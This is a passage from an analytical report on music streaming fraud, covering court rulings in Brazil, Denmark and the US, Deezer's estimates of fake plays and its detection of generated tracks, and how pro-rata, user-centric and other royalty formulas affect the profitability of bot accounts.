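- In April 2026 a court ruled against Boom de Seguidores, which sold plays on Spotify, SoundCloud and YouTube Music. It ordered a permanent block on the site's domain and on any related ones, according to IFPI's *São Paulo Court Finds Streaming Fraud Enabling Site “Boom de Seguidores” liable* (2026).

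All three courts treated the sales as misleading advertising. Under this reasoning, the victims are the people misled by inflated counts about how popular something is. Prosecutors therefore don't have to trace royalties from a fake play to the musician who lost them, which makes consumer law convenient for acting against a seller who never collects royalties.

The effect of these rulings is less clear. Brazilian authorities took down 14 websites in 2020. The next year they closed 10 services and another 20 stopped selling, yet investigators in Operation Authêntica later identified 38 local sites. Closing sites did not end the trade, though these figures measure enforcement rather than fake plays. Going after a wholesaler may do more. A court order blocked JustAnotherPanel, which supplied the technology behind many resellers, and IFPI said this disrupted at least 43 services in Brazil and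 affected 1,131 resellers abroad.

Stopping every seller of fake streams would not stop people like Smith and the Danish executive, who ran their own accounts. CMU's sources, who gave no figures, believe that most streaming fraud is of this sort, designed to take money from the royalty pool on a large scale, and that musicians who buy plays account for a tiny fraction of it.

### What prosecutors have to prove

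These cases rest on quite different legal theories:

| Legal theory | Example | What the prosecutor or claimant must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wire fraud | Smith, United States | A deliberate scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using interstate or international electronic communications |
| Data fraud | The Danish executive | Unlawful interference with the result of data processing, for an unjust gain |
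| Copyright infringement | The Danish executive's 37 copied tracks | Copying or distribution of protected music without permission |
| Misleading advertising | Brazilian sellers | Commercial conduct that misleads consumers |

Wire fraud depends on deception. Smith supplied plenty of it, from the invented names on his accounts to his denials when companies challenged him. (He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, for which the central element is an agreement to commit the fraud.)

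The Danish offence of data fraud is a closer fit for how streaming works. In an unrelated case, a district court recorded the charge as unlawfully influencing the result of data processing to obtain an unjust gain (Retten i Næstved, 2024), which comes close to a legal description of reward hacking. Pro-rata payment is data processing, and adding bot plays changes the result, so prosecutors don't need to identify an employee who believed the listeners were real.

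Prosecutors still have to show that the influence on the royalty pool was unlawful, since a fan who leaves a favourite album playing overnight also changes how the pool is divided. This was easy to show in the Danish case, because one man had created the accounts, released the tracks and received the money. It would be harder if the plays came from real subscribers' accounts. CMU reported that fraudsters increasingly hijack such accounts and mix fake plays with the owner's own listening. An investigator would then have to identify the fake plays and find out who directed them.

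Copyright is the weakest of these tools against streaming fraud because it doesn't depend on whether anyone listened. It covered only about 5% of the Danish executive's tracks, and it would cover none of a catalogue of generated songs that copy nobody's work. Prosecutors could still bring fraud charges over fake streams of those songs.

In some countries, a rival business or trade body could also sue under unfair competition law. It would need to show misleading commercial conduct that distorts competition. As in the Brazilian rulings, a court could stop a seller without proof of how much any musician had lost.

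None of the criminal cases has a reported plan for repaying musicians. In Denmark, the High Court declined to rule on the rights holders' compensation claims and left them to a separate civil suit. Maria Fredenslund, who runs the Rights Alliance, said she feared that restitution was "not a real possibility" if even this case didn't produce it. Her worry seems reasonable, because the Danish courts had a confessed source of the plays, a fixed catalogue and a minimum loss, and the musicians still had to start again in another court seven years after the Rights Alliance first reported the man.

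### The US Copyright Office inquiry

In the United States, lawmakers are still gathering evidence. Congress requested an inquiry in a May 21, 2026 letter from Representative Scott Fitzgerald, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its notice of inquiry on October 7, the day after Smith's sentencing. *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* (Houghton, 2026) calls Smith's case the catalyst. His sentence came too late to have prompted the request, but his guilty plea, two months before the letter, may have played a part.

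The office wants to know how common streaming fraud is on different services, what contributes to it and how it affects the music industry. It also asks which deterrents companies use and how well they work. It has already noted that services, distributors, rights organisations and law enforcement have tried to prevent fraud "with varying degrees of success".

According to Houghton, the office also seeks evidence on how streaming fraud relates to AI-generated music, and on possible laws or regulations to recover stolen royalties and ban offenders permanently. It may be asking about both remedies because, in the Danish and American cases, courts took the money from the offenders without returning it to musicians, and Smith moved to other distributors after one threatened to remove his releases.

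The office is collecting information to help Congress decide whether to do anything more about streaming fraud, and its notice allows for voluntary measures as well as new statutes or regulations. Houghton sees the inquiry as the federal government formally acknowledging that streaming fraud is a serious criminal enterprise, but that overstates what the office has done. Prosecutors had already established in court that such fraud can be a crime.

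The deadline for initial comments was November 23, and the office will accept replies until December 21. In February 2026 Victoria Oakley of IFPI, a trade group for record companies, and Mitch Glazier of the RIAA, its American counterpart, had already called for coordinated action across the industry, as Music Business Worldwide's *São Paulo court shuts streaming fraud site* (2026) reported. They argued that fraudsters exploit gaps in streaming platforms' protections, and that generative AI has industrialised the problem. In April Melissa Morgia, who leads IFPI's work on content protection, said that labels, distributors and platforms must all take active steps to prevent and detect fraud.

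The court cases only partly support the claim about AI. Smith made many times as much as the Danish executive, who didn't use generated songs, but Smith also ran thousands of accounts, while the executive had 69. The Brazilian suspect allegedly used AI too, and earned about $65,000.

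## How much streaming is fake, and how much of it involves generated music?

The most detailed figures on how common streaming fraud is come from the French service Deezer, which judged 8% of all its plays in 2025 to be fraudulent. In some months, it judged up to 85% of plays of generated tracks to be fraudulent. Even so, Deezer's numbers imply that generated music accounts for at most about a third of the fraudulent plays on its service.

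### Who has measured it

In 2021 France's culture minister asked the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a public body, to study fake plays. The CNM concluded that at least 1% to 3% of plays in France were fake. It had approached all the major services, including Apple Music, YouTube and Amazon Music, according to CNM's *Faux streams, vrai phénomène* (2023). Its data came from Spotify, Deezer, Qobuz and a panel of distributors, according to RightsTech's *Streaming fraud accounts for at least 1-3% of plays in France* (2023). In a note on the results, the CNM's president (2023) complained that the three services had used different detection methods and looked at different things, which made it very hard to explain why their results differed.

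Deezer's 8% is newer and covers its whole catalogue. Deezer (2026) published it on January 29, along with the 85% figure for generated tracks.

| | CNM | Deezer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | January 2023 | January 2026 |
| Plays covered | France, mainly three services | All plays on Deezer in 2025 |
| Who identified the fakes | Each service, by its own method | Deezer, by its own method |
| Fake share of plays | At least 1% to 3% | 8% |

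The two figures cover different services and countries and rely on different methods, so the difference between 3% and 8% is not evidence of growth. They also provide little information about the largest companies. The CNM combined Spotify's data with that of smaller services, and RightsTech does not list Apple among the companies that supplied data. The U.S. Copyright Office inquiry may fill some of this gap.

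Most of those who publish figures on streaming fraud have a stake in them. A streaming service that reports little fraud reassures the labels and artists whose money it divides. Companies that sell fraud detection benefit when the problem looks large. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, cites the co-chief executive of one such company, Beatdapp, in an article on the financial damage.

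Deezer has both interests. It announced the 85% figure and the sale of its detector for generated music together, so it gains if other companies find the figure alarming. But it also tells artists that the effect on their royalties at Deezer is minimal, because it doesn't pay for the fake plays it finds. The two claims are compatible, and a commercial interest doesn't make either false, but outsiders can't check them without Deezer's records.

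### Half the uploads, but few of the plays

Deezer has used its detector on new music since the start of 2025. The number of generated tracks arriving each day has more than quadrupled since that spring:

| | Generated tracks per day | Share of all uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

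The law firm Venable (2026) cites the April 2026 figures as evidence that fraud with generated music is no longer theoretical. The June figures come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), whose headline omits the qualification about peak days. That qualification was still there in October, so the share on an ordinary day is probably somewhat lower.

Deezer received roughly 91,000 non-generated tracks a day in April 2025, 94,000 in January 2026 and 95,000 in April 2026, calculated from the daily counts and percentages. The growth in uploads therefore came mostly from generated music, which added to a steady supply of other recordings rather than replacing them.

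One of Deezer's totals doesn't fit its other figures. In Deezer's press announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported more than 42 million generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had already counted 13.4 million for 2025, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026. That is nearly 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 a day that Deezer reported for June. The total may include older tracks that Deezer found by rescanning its catalogue, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

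Generated tracks make up about half of new uploads to Deezer but receive only 1% to 3% of plays. New uploads compete with decades of existing recordings, and Deezer does not recommend tracks that it identifies as generated. Generated tracks' share of plays has still risen, from about 0.5% as reported in September 2025 (Deezer, 2025).

### How Deezer recognises a generated track

An AI music system usually generates music in a compressed form, which a decoder then expands into a full audio signal. Many decoders do this in stages, each time inserting zeros between the existing values and smoothing over the gaps with a small filter.

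*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, shows mathematically why this leaves a trace. Inserting zeros copies the signal's frequency spectrum, including its strong spike at zero frequency, at regular intervals. The filter is too small to remove all the copies, so faint spikes remain at evenly spaced frequencies. A stage that expands the signal eightfold leaves five spikes. Later stages copy the earlier spikes too, so the open-source decoder Encodec, which expands by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, produces 161.

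The spikes' positions depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. The researchers trained one decoder four times, varying the training music or the random starting values, and found the spikes in the same places each time. A very simple detector can therefore average the spectrum over a whole song, which blurs the melody but leaves the spikes, and then use a small statistical model to check for a generator's pattern. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said his team had started with more complicated AI methods before realising that plain signal processing would work for most generators.

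Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human recordings. At 90,000 tracks of each kind per day, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 10 human recordings.

Those rates may not hold for altered music or for music from a generator that the detector wasn't trained on. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) built an early Deezer detector that was 99.8% accurate in the laboratory. After some ordinary changes to the audio, it recognised almost none of the generated samples from several decoders. Training it on altered audio restored its accuracy, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method". The detector in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* identified every track from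 one version of the music generator Udio, but only 40% from another version that wasn't in its training data. A larger detector caught 96% of the same tracks, so they must contain other signs that they were generated.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) still calls altered audio an open problem, though it proposes a design that withstands one common type of alteration. Buyers also can't compare detectors by their advertised accuracy because, as *ArtifactBench* (2026) points out, developers use different training music, clip lengths and scoring methods.

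When these detectors find no familiar trace, they tend to treat a track as human-made, so altered audio and new generators make Deezer's count of generated music too low. The count can also be too high, because Deezer calls the tracks it flags "fully AI-generated" even though people may have made part of them. Moussallam told TechRadar that the detector measures only how strong the traces of AI are and can't tell whether a person wrote the lyrics or played some of the parts. He is seeing strong traces more often in music by human artists who use AI tools.

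False alarms also matter more when Deezer searches a large collection for a single match. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October had at least one generated track in their playlists. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 human recording in 10,000, about 10% of people with 1,000 songs would have a false match. Such errors could explain part of the 57%, but probably not most of it. Having one generated track doesn't mean that someone listens to much generated music, but the finding suggests that it reaches real listeners, often without their knowledge. In the accompanying survey of streaming users, 74% believed they had none in their playlists.

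### Why most fake plays can still go to other music

Deezer said it had stopped paying for 85% of plays of generated tracks, which Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, misreported as 85% of the tracks themselves. The two shares can be very different. If bots play 10 tracks a total of 8,500 times and people play another 990 tracks a total of 1,500 times, 85% of the plays are fake, but bots played only 1% of the tracks.

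Deezer also goes too far when it says that fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading generated tracks, because a few operators with many bots could produce most of the plays even if most uploaders were hobbyists with few listeners. The 85% is the highest monthly figure for 2025, not the average.

The share of all streaming fraud that involves generated music also depends on how many plays those tracks receive. By Deezer's highest figures, generated music gets 3% of plays, and 85% of those are fake, which would be 25,500 out of every 1,000,000 plays on the service.

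| | Generated tracks | Other music | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All plays | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fake plays | 25,500 | 54,500 | 80,000 |
| Fake share of plays | 85% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Share of all fake plays | 32% | 68% | 100% |

A play of a generated track is about 15 times as likely to be fake as a play of other music. But other music has 32 times as many plays, so it still receives about two-thirds of the fake ones. This assumes that generated tracks have 3% of all plays. If they have 1%, their share of fake plays falls from about a third to 11%. Their share was about 4% based on the figures from September 2025, when Deezer judged up to 70% of plays of generated tracks fraudulent.

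This fits the motives the CNM (2023) described in a presentation of its study. It described established artists who want to stay in the charts, emerging artists who hope to impress playlist editors or get a better contract, and people who want to harm a competitor by getting its music removed. All of them want plays of particular songs, so they have no use for thousands of anonymous tracks. Generated music mainly suits another group in the presentation, people who create music projects purely to collect royalties.

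The 85% also depends partly on Deezer's policy. Deezer keeps generated tracks out of recommendations, which reduces the number of people who hear them but doesn't affect bots already set to play particular tracks. In the example, generated tracks have 4,500 real plays. If recommendations tripled that number and bot plays stayed the same, the fake share would fall from 85% to 65%. A service that recommends generated music could have just as much fraud as Deezer and report a much lower percentage.

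Deezer could settle the question for its own service by publishing the share of all detected fake plays that went to generated tracks in a given period. It presumably has the data, since it already identifies both fake plays and generated tracks. The calculation above has to combine monthly peaks with a yearly average, and generated music could have received more than half of the fake plays in a month when other fraud was unusually low. Comparable figures from Spotify and Apple would show whether Deezer is typical.

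### What the estimates miss

A service can count only the fraud that it detects. What it reports depends on the true amount of fraud and on two kinds of error:

measured share = (true share × proportion of fake plays caught) + (real share × proportion of real plays wrongly flagged)

If Deezer caught 80% of fake plays and flagged no real ones, its measured 8% would mean that 10% of plays were fake. If it caught only half, the true share would be 16%. If it caught 80% but also wrongly flagged 1% of real plays, the true share would be about 9% rather than 10%.

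Deezer's announcements give error rates for recognising generated audio but none for recognising fake plays, so nobody outside the company can make this correction. The CNM's "at least" is a reasonable assumption, since people who commit fraud try to hide it and most listeners behave normally, but it could be wrong, because a service whose system flags too many genuine plays could overstate fraud. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a service that improves its detection will report more fraud even if the true amount stays the same.

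The fraud that services detect is probably clumsier than the fraud they miss. For example, the Danish executive's few accounts stood out, but fake plays on hijacked accounts are harder to find. Moussallam says AI music lets people spread fake plays over more tracks, as Smith did, so undetected fraud may involve more generated music than detected fraud does.

On Deezer, undetected fake plays of generated tracks would not be enough to change the overall result. Even if all 30,000 plays of generated tracks in the example were fake, other music would still have 54,500 fake plays. For generated music to account for most of the fraud, more than a quarter of the fake plays that Deezer attributes to other music would have to be on generated tracks that its detector had missed. That is hard to reconcile with a detector that misses 2 tracks in 1,000, but people who commit fraud have more reason than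 others to disguise their audio.

### Real listeners, false artists

Some people collect royalties on generated songs with few or no bots by placing the songs on a real artist's page. Distributors supply the artist's name with each track, so if somebody submits a generated song under an established singer's name and the service accepts it, the song may appear among her own releases. Her fans then play it because they think it is hers, and the uploader collects the royalties. Venable lists impersonation and misleading artist pages among the methods people combine with bot plays.

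The estimates of fake plays probably leave this out almost entirely. The accounts belong to real subscribers who chose to press play, so their behaviour doesn't look suspicious to a service. The play count accurately measures listening, but the money goes to the wrong person.

Each false upload probably earns little. If 10,000 fans each played a song once, it would make about $30 at the 0.3 cents per play that Smith reported. Someone would need to target many artists to earn much, and cheap generated songs make that easier. They also wouldn't have to pay for bot accounts, because the listeners are real fans.

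A related practice is to release a real recording under a false name. Lyman-Schmidt (2026), in *AI Bots Stole My Music*, describes how a longtime listener alerted his Philadelphia folk duo, Makeshift Hammer, to an album called *Blue Road* by "Carey Dupont", an artist with no other releases and no website. Despite the article's title, the songs were the duo's own recordings, slightly slowed down or sped up. The names had been slightly changed too, from "All My Friends" to "All My Friend" and from "Blue Way" to "Blue Road".

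The album was on every streaming service, but the musicians would not have found it by searching for their band's name. They found out because a fan recognised the music, much as a member of Trias had recognised his band's recording in the Danish case. An artist is more likely to notice a generated song herself when it is put on her own page, where it appears among her releases.

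## Which royalty formulas make fake listeners profitable?

A bot account makes money for its operator whenever this figure is above zero:

profit = plays × payment per play − cost of the account

In his 2017 email, Smith expected each account to play 636 tracks a day at half a cent each, or $3.18 a day and $95.40 in a 30-day month. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) puts a typical subscription at around $10 a month. Smith probably paid less per account, because he used family plans, which were cheaper per user. By his own estimate, each account would bring in at least $85 a month more than its fee.

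At the 0.3 cents per play he later reported, the same account would still earn $57. He had other costs, but the margin was large enough to cover them.

### Why pro-rata payment favours heavy accounts

Suppose every account pays $10 a month and the service passes on 70% of it, the proportion that Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero use. Under pro-rata payment, each play then earns $7 divided by the average number of plays per account. If a play earns half a cent, the average is 1,400 plays a month. One of Smith's bots would have made 19,080 plays, 13.6 times the average, and earned him about $95.

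An account bought at full price therefore breaks even at 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times the average number of plays. In this example, that is 2,000 plays a month, or 67 a day. A keen listener could play that many in about two and a half hours, so a service can't treat everyone above the break-even point as a bot.

### Dividing each subscriber's own fee

User-centric payment removes this advantage. Let F(j) be subscriber j's fee, r the share of it that goes to royalties, t(i,j) the number of times j played artist i, and T(j) the total number of j's plays. Then

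payment to artist i = the sum, over all subscribers j, of r × F(j) × t(i,j) ÷ T(j)

Suppose two subscribers each pay $10, and $14 of the total goes to royalties. One plays artist A 10 times and the other plays artist B 90 times. Pro-rata payment gives A $1.40 and B $12.60, while user-centric payment gives each artist $7.

For a bot that plays only its operator's tracks, t(i,j) ÷ T(j) adds up to 1 across those tracks. The operator gets back $7 of his $10 monthly fee whether the bot makes one play or 19,080, so he loses $3 a month on each account. Smith's 1,040 accounts would have lost him about $3,100 a month instead of earning him about $88,800 after fees. Generated tracks don't change this, because spreading the plays over more tracks leaves the total at $7 per account.

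A discounted subscription doesn't make a bot profitable either, as long as the service divides only the fee that the bot's account paid. If the service instead gave every account an equal $7 share of the pool, a bot on any family-plan place costing less than $7 would make a profit. The theory papers mostly leave this out because they assume that all subscribers pay the same.

### When somebody else pays the fee

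The argument depends on the operator paying for his own accounts. If he uses a stolen card, he collects $7 and the cardholder or the service bears the cost. Free trials are similar if the service pays royalties on them out of its own money. (If it assigns them no revenue, the bot earns nothing.)

Hijacked accounts are the hardest case for user-centric payment, which can make them more valuable to hijackers. Suppose a subscriber plays only 20 tracks a month and a hijacker adds 20 fake plays. The hijacker earns 10 cents under pro-rata payment at half a cent per play, but $3.50 under user-centric payment, which gives him half of the subscriber's $7. User-centric payment lowers the most he can get from one account from $95 to less than $7, but he needs far fewer plays to get a good part of it. The artists whom the subscriber chose to play bear the entire loss.

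Ad-funded accounts pay no subscription fee that a service could divide among artists. The service could instead divide the advertising revenue from each account, but then a bot that loads the ads earns royalties at the advertisers' expense. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2024), in *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms*, note that more than half of streaming users pay nothing, although subscriptions bring in almost 90% of revenue. Most of the money therefore comes from subscriptions, where user-centric payment works best.

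### What makes a rule fraud-proof

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, ask which payout rules have this kind of protection built in. They take Smith's case as their starting point. In their model every subscriber pays one unit, the service passes on a fixed fraction of the total, and a rule turns the table of who played whom into payments. They define three kinds of resistance:

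- A rule is fraud-proof if adding k fake accounts never raises the combined income of any group of artists by more than k fees.
- It is bribery-proof if changing what k existing subscribers play never raises a group's income by more than k fees.
- It is Sybil-proof if an artist gains nothing by splitting into several names or merging with others, as long as each listener's plays of them add up to the same number. The name comes from Sybil attacks on computer networks, in which one person poses as many.

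The first two definitions refer to groups because limiting the effect on each artist's income isn't enough. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero had earlier proposed "click-fraud-proofness", which requires that a change in one subscriber's plays can't alter any single artist's income by more than one subscription fee. Somebody with thousands of invented artists could stay within that limit for each of them and still gain a great deal overall.

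Ghosh and colleagues also require a rule to ignore the names of users and artists and to pay nothing to an artist nobody plays. Without the second requirement, a service could defeat bots by paying every artist the same amount, but anyone with a music generator could then register ten thousand artists and collect a payment for each.

Pro-rata payment fails the first two tests. For example, 1,000 subscribers might each play one artist once while another account plays a new artist 1,000 times. If each subscription costs $10 and the service pays out 70%, the new artist receives half of the $7,007 pool, so a $10 account earns $3,503.50.

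User-centric payment passes all three because it calculates what each subscriber's fee contributes to each artist and adds up the results. A new account therefore brings in its own royalty share and takes nothing from any artist's existing income, so no group can gain more than that share. Changing a bribed subscriber's plays is equivalent to removing her and then adding her back with the new plays. Removing her can't raise anyone's income, and adding her back raises the group's income by at most one royalty share. Both results extend to many accounts because the accounts can be added or changed one at a time.

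However, the bribery result only rules out profit for an artist who pays a subscriber's whole fee, as a streaming farm might. A subscriber who already pays for her own account might accept $2 to leave an album playing overnight, which could redirect nearly $7 to the artist under user-centric payment.

Pro-rata payment is "strongly" Sybil-proof, meaning that a group's income depends only on its total plays, however those plays are distributed among listeners and artist names. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it is the only rule with this property that treats artists alike. Under such a rule, an artist's payment can depend only on the artist's plays, the total plays and the number of subscribers. Splitting an artist in two must leave the combined payment unchanged, so payments must rise linearly with plays. An artist with no plays gets nothing and one with all the plays gets the whole pool,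 which leaves only the pro-rata formula. Because pro-rata payment is not fraud-proof, no rule that treats artists alike can be both strongly Sybil-proof and fraud-proof.

An alternative formula splits each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists she played, however often she played them. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero derive it from the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain. An artist can't earn more by getting existing fans to repeat a track, which also removes a reason to release many short songs. But artists can gain by splitting into several names. If a listener plays two artists and one of them becomes two names, that artist's share of her fee rises from a half to two-thirds. Generated music lets an uploader fill as many names as he likes, although a listener still has to play each one.

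### The two principles behind the formulas

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) explain why the main formulas behave so differently, starting with two conditions. Homogeneity requires that if every listener plays one artist twice as often as another, the first artist's score must be twice the second's. Additivity requires that an artist's score across two separate groups of listeners equal the sum of the artist's scores in each group.

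Additivity means each listener can be considered separately, and homogeneity then makes her influence on an artist's payment proportional to her plays of that artist. The only choice left is each listener's weight. If two people who play an artist equally often must affect that artist equally, every play has the same weight, which gives pro-rata payment. If all subscribers must have the same total influence, the formula is user-centric payment. A bot can gain influence under pro-rata payment by multiplying its plays for almost nothing, but under user-centric payment it has to buy another subscription.

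### Finding the suspicious artists

Ghosh and colleagues define a group of artists' "potentially suspicious profit" as the most that any set of accounts could have added to the group's income after subtracting those accounts' fees. To detect fraud, a service using pro-rata payment might look for a small group of artists for whom this figure is high. Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding such a group is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the catalogue grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

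The proof converts a known hard problem into this one. It represents accounts as points on the left and artists as points on the right, with a line wherever an account plays an artist. In the cases constructed for the proof, an account contributes to the suspicious profit only if the chosen artists receive all of its plays. The service must therefore find a few artists who receive all the plays from many accounts. This is equivalent to the known hard problem of finding many points on the left that together connect to very few on the right.

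Services may still be able to catch fraud, because the theorem covers the worst case and uses only play counts. A service also has payment details and other records. The search is hard largely because the service doesn't know which artists belong together, and payment details can reveal that. A small group of real artists with devoted fans can also have a high score, so a high score doesn't prove fraud.

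### Can a service keep pro-rata payment?

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, argues that the usual criticism of the pro-rata rule overlooks that services remove the most blatant fake plays. In his model, artists can buy fake accounts, each of which can make only a limited number of undetected plays. If that limit is low enough, no artist gains by cheating, whatever the others do.

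For an artist with hardly any real listeners, a fake account's break-even number of plays is the average number per account, multiplied by the fake account's cost and divided by the part of its fee that goes to royalties. If the account costs $12, including a $10 fee, and $7 goes to royalties, cheating is profitable only if the account can make more than about 1.7 times the average number of plays undetected.

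Above that limit some artists cheat, but Yu proves that the total stays bounded. Each fake play reduces the value of every play, including the cheater's own, so eventually another account isn't worth its cost. He finds this reassuring. With the same prices, though, his formula allows a great deal of fraud:

| Undetected plays per fake account | Upper limit on fake plays as a share of all plays |
| --- | --- |
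| 1.7 times the average | 0% |
| 2 times | 29% |
| 3 times | 64% |
| 13.6 times (Smith's 2017 plan) | 94% |

A service approaches these limits when many people cheat at once. A single cheater would stop earlier, because more of the dilution falls on his own plays, but at Smith's rate he would still expand until about three-quarters of all plays were fake. The model leaves out police, clawbacks and limits on effort. These obstacles probably matter a lot in practice, since the 8% Deezer measured is far below the upper figures.

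Yu also shows that fraud can make the distribution "fairer" by raising the lowest income among artists, but this result counts bot operators as artists. Once anyone can join without a real audience, the lowest earners are the ones who cheat, and their gains come partly from honest musicians.

His more useful proposal is to pay part of the money pro rata and the rest by the user-centric rule. An even split would raise the safe limit from 1.7 to 2.4 times the average. But to deter accounts as active as Smith's, the service could pay only about 6% of the money pro rata, so a mixture works only if detection already catches the busiest bots.

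### Minimums, caps and upload fees

Services can also keep the pro-rata formula and add restrictions. To see what each one does, it helps to include the cost of the music:

profit per fake play = payment per play − (account cost ÷ plays counted per account) − (track cost ÷ plays per track)

At Smith's planned rate, a $10 account costs 0.05 cents per play, which leaves 0.45 cents of the royalty to pay for the track. Spreading his planned plays over 100,000 tracks would give each track 2,414 plays a year, so the operator could spend up to $10.80 per track and still recover the cost within a year. A human recording that cost $500 would need about 112,000 plays to recover its cost. Cheap generated tracks therefore make it affordable to spread plays thinly. Each restriction affects a different part of this calculation.

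Spotify announced in 2023 that tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays a year would earn no recording royalties. This rule only slightly limits how thinly an operator can spread fake plays. Smith's planned 241 million plays a year could have brought 241,000 tracks up to that threshold. A minimum helps only if it forces operators to put enough fake plays on each track for the service to notice.

A minimum play count can also give people a new reason to cheat. If the minimum is 1,000 plays and each play pays half a cent, an artist with 900 plays earns nothing. Adding 100 fake plays would bring in $5, or 5 cents per fake play instead of half a cent. Yu finds that a low minimum doesn't affect existing cheaters, but a slightly higher one makes them buy enough extra plays to qualify. Those extra plays dilute royalties further, which leaves every artist worse off, including the cheaters. He doesn't analyse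 very high minimums, which would exclude more honest musicians.

A minimum play count has a clearer effect on someone who uploads generated tracks in bulk and waits for a few real plays of each. If 100,000 tracks get 50 plays each, they earn $25,000 without the minimum and nothing with it. Bulk uploading may be a good reason to have the rule, but it is a different problem from bots.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, object that a minimum play count doesn't account for how much an artist matters to particular listeners. An artist with 800 plays might have two fans who play nobody else, and both might cancel their subscriptions if the artist left. They suggest setting a minimum for each listener instead, so that a listener's plays of an artist count only if there are enough of them. This would protect artists with a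 few devoted fans, but a bot could easily reach the minimum by repeating tracks.

**A cap on the plays counted per user** limits each account instead of each track, so adding more generated tracks doesn't get around it. If a service counted only 1,000 plays a month, the limit Deezer announced in 2023, one of Smith's bots would earn $5 instead of $95.40 at half a cent per play. That is less than the price of a full subscription, but it could still exceed the price of a discounted place. To earn more, the operator would need more accounts, which cost money.

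The cap also affects real enthusiasts, since someone who listens for two hours a day plays about 1,590 tracks a month. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero suggest scaling down such a listener's plays in proportion. Each would then count as about 63% of a play, and her favourite artists would keep the same shares of her influence.

**A fee per upload** falls hardest on operators who spread their plays over the most tracks. At $1 a track, 200 tracks cost $200 and 100,000 tracks cost $100,000, about 8% of the $1.2 million that Smith hoped to make in a year. A fee of about $11 would remove the profit altogether, but an honest musician would then need 2,200 plays of a track just to recover the fee, so the service would mostly be charging people whose music earns very little. A flat annual charge for unlimited uploads doesn't deter fraud in the same way, because extra tracks add nothing to the bill.

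Cheap generation still leaves the operator more money for the fee. But even a small fee can become the largest expense for a track that costs almost nothing to make, which isn't true for a band that has paid for studio time.

### What a safer formula costs honest artists

Ghosh and colleagues propose a compromise called ScaledUserProp. The service takes a larger commission from light listeners and a smaller one from heavy listeners, then divides the rest of each subscriber's fee among the artists she played. The more a subscriber plays, the more of her fee goes to those artists, up to the full amount.

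Consider four accounts that each pay $10, with 70% of the total going to artists. Three of them make 100 plays each and the fourth makes 700:

| Payout rule | Royalties from each light account | Royalties from the heavy account | Profit if the heavy account is a bot | Payment per play, light and heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-rata | $2.80 | $19.60 | $9.60 | 2.8 and 2.8 cents |
| User-centric | $7.00 | $7.00 | −$3.00 | 7.0 and 1.0 cents |
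| ScaledUserProp | $6.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 | 6.0 and 1.4 cents |

ScaledUserProp is fraud-proof, but the bot only breaks even, so any discount on its account could make it profitable. However, payments per play vary less than under user-centric payment. Ghosh and colleagues found the same in the listening histories of about 583,000 real users. Of the three fraud-proof rules they tested, ScaledUserProp brought payments per play closest together, especially when the service kept a substantial commission. Splitting each fee equally among artists left them furthest apart.

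Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can set a fixed limit on how many times more one artist earns per play than another. Suppose a service guaranteed that no artist's average payment per play would be more than ten times another's. A bot could then play its operator's tracks so many times that, even at a tenth of the normal payment, they would take almost the whole pool.

A change to user-centric payment would shift royalties from artists whose fans listen a lot to artists whose fans listen only a little. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite a study by Meyn and colleagues, based on data from 3,326 participants, that estimated the shift at nearly €170 million a year on Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres.

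Under user-centric payment, more listening can reduce an artist's income. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) gives the example of a subscriber who plays two artists 5 times each, so each receives half of her contribution. If she instead plays the first 10 times and the second 90 times, the first artist has twice as many plays but gets only a tenth of the money. Pro-rata payment satisfies all five of the paper's conditions for how payments should respond to changes in listening, while user-centric payment satisfies one. The same two economists had favoured user-centric payment in 2023, when they were testing resistance to fraud and whether subscribers' money went to the artists they played.

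A service may also have a commercial reason to keep pro-rata payment. *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) compares pro-rata and user-centric payment in a model where artists stay only if they earn enough. According to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's summary, both the service and its artists can prefer pro-rata payment, even though it makes light listeners subsidise heavy ones. If one artist is extremely popular with heavy listeners, the service might not be profitable under user-centric payment.

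## Which changes to streaming payout rules have held up?

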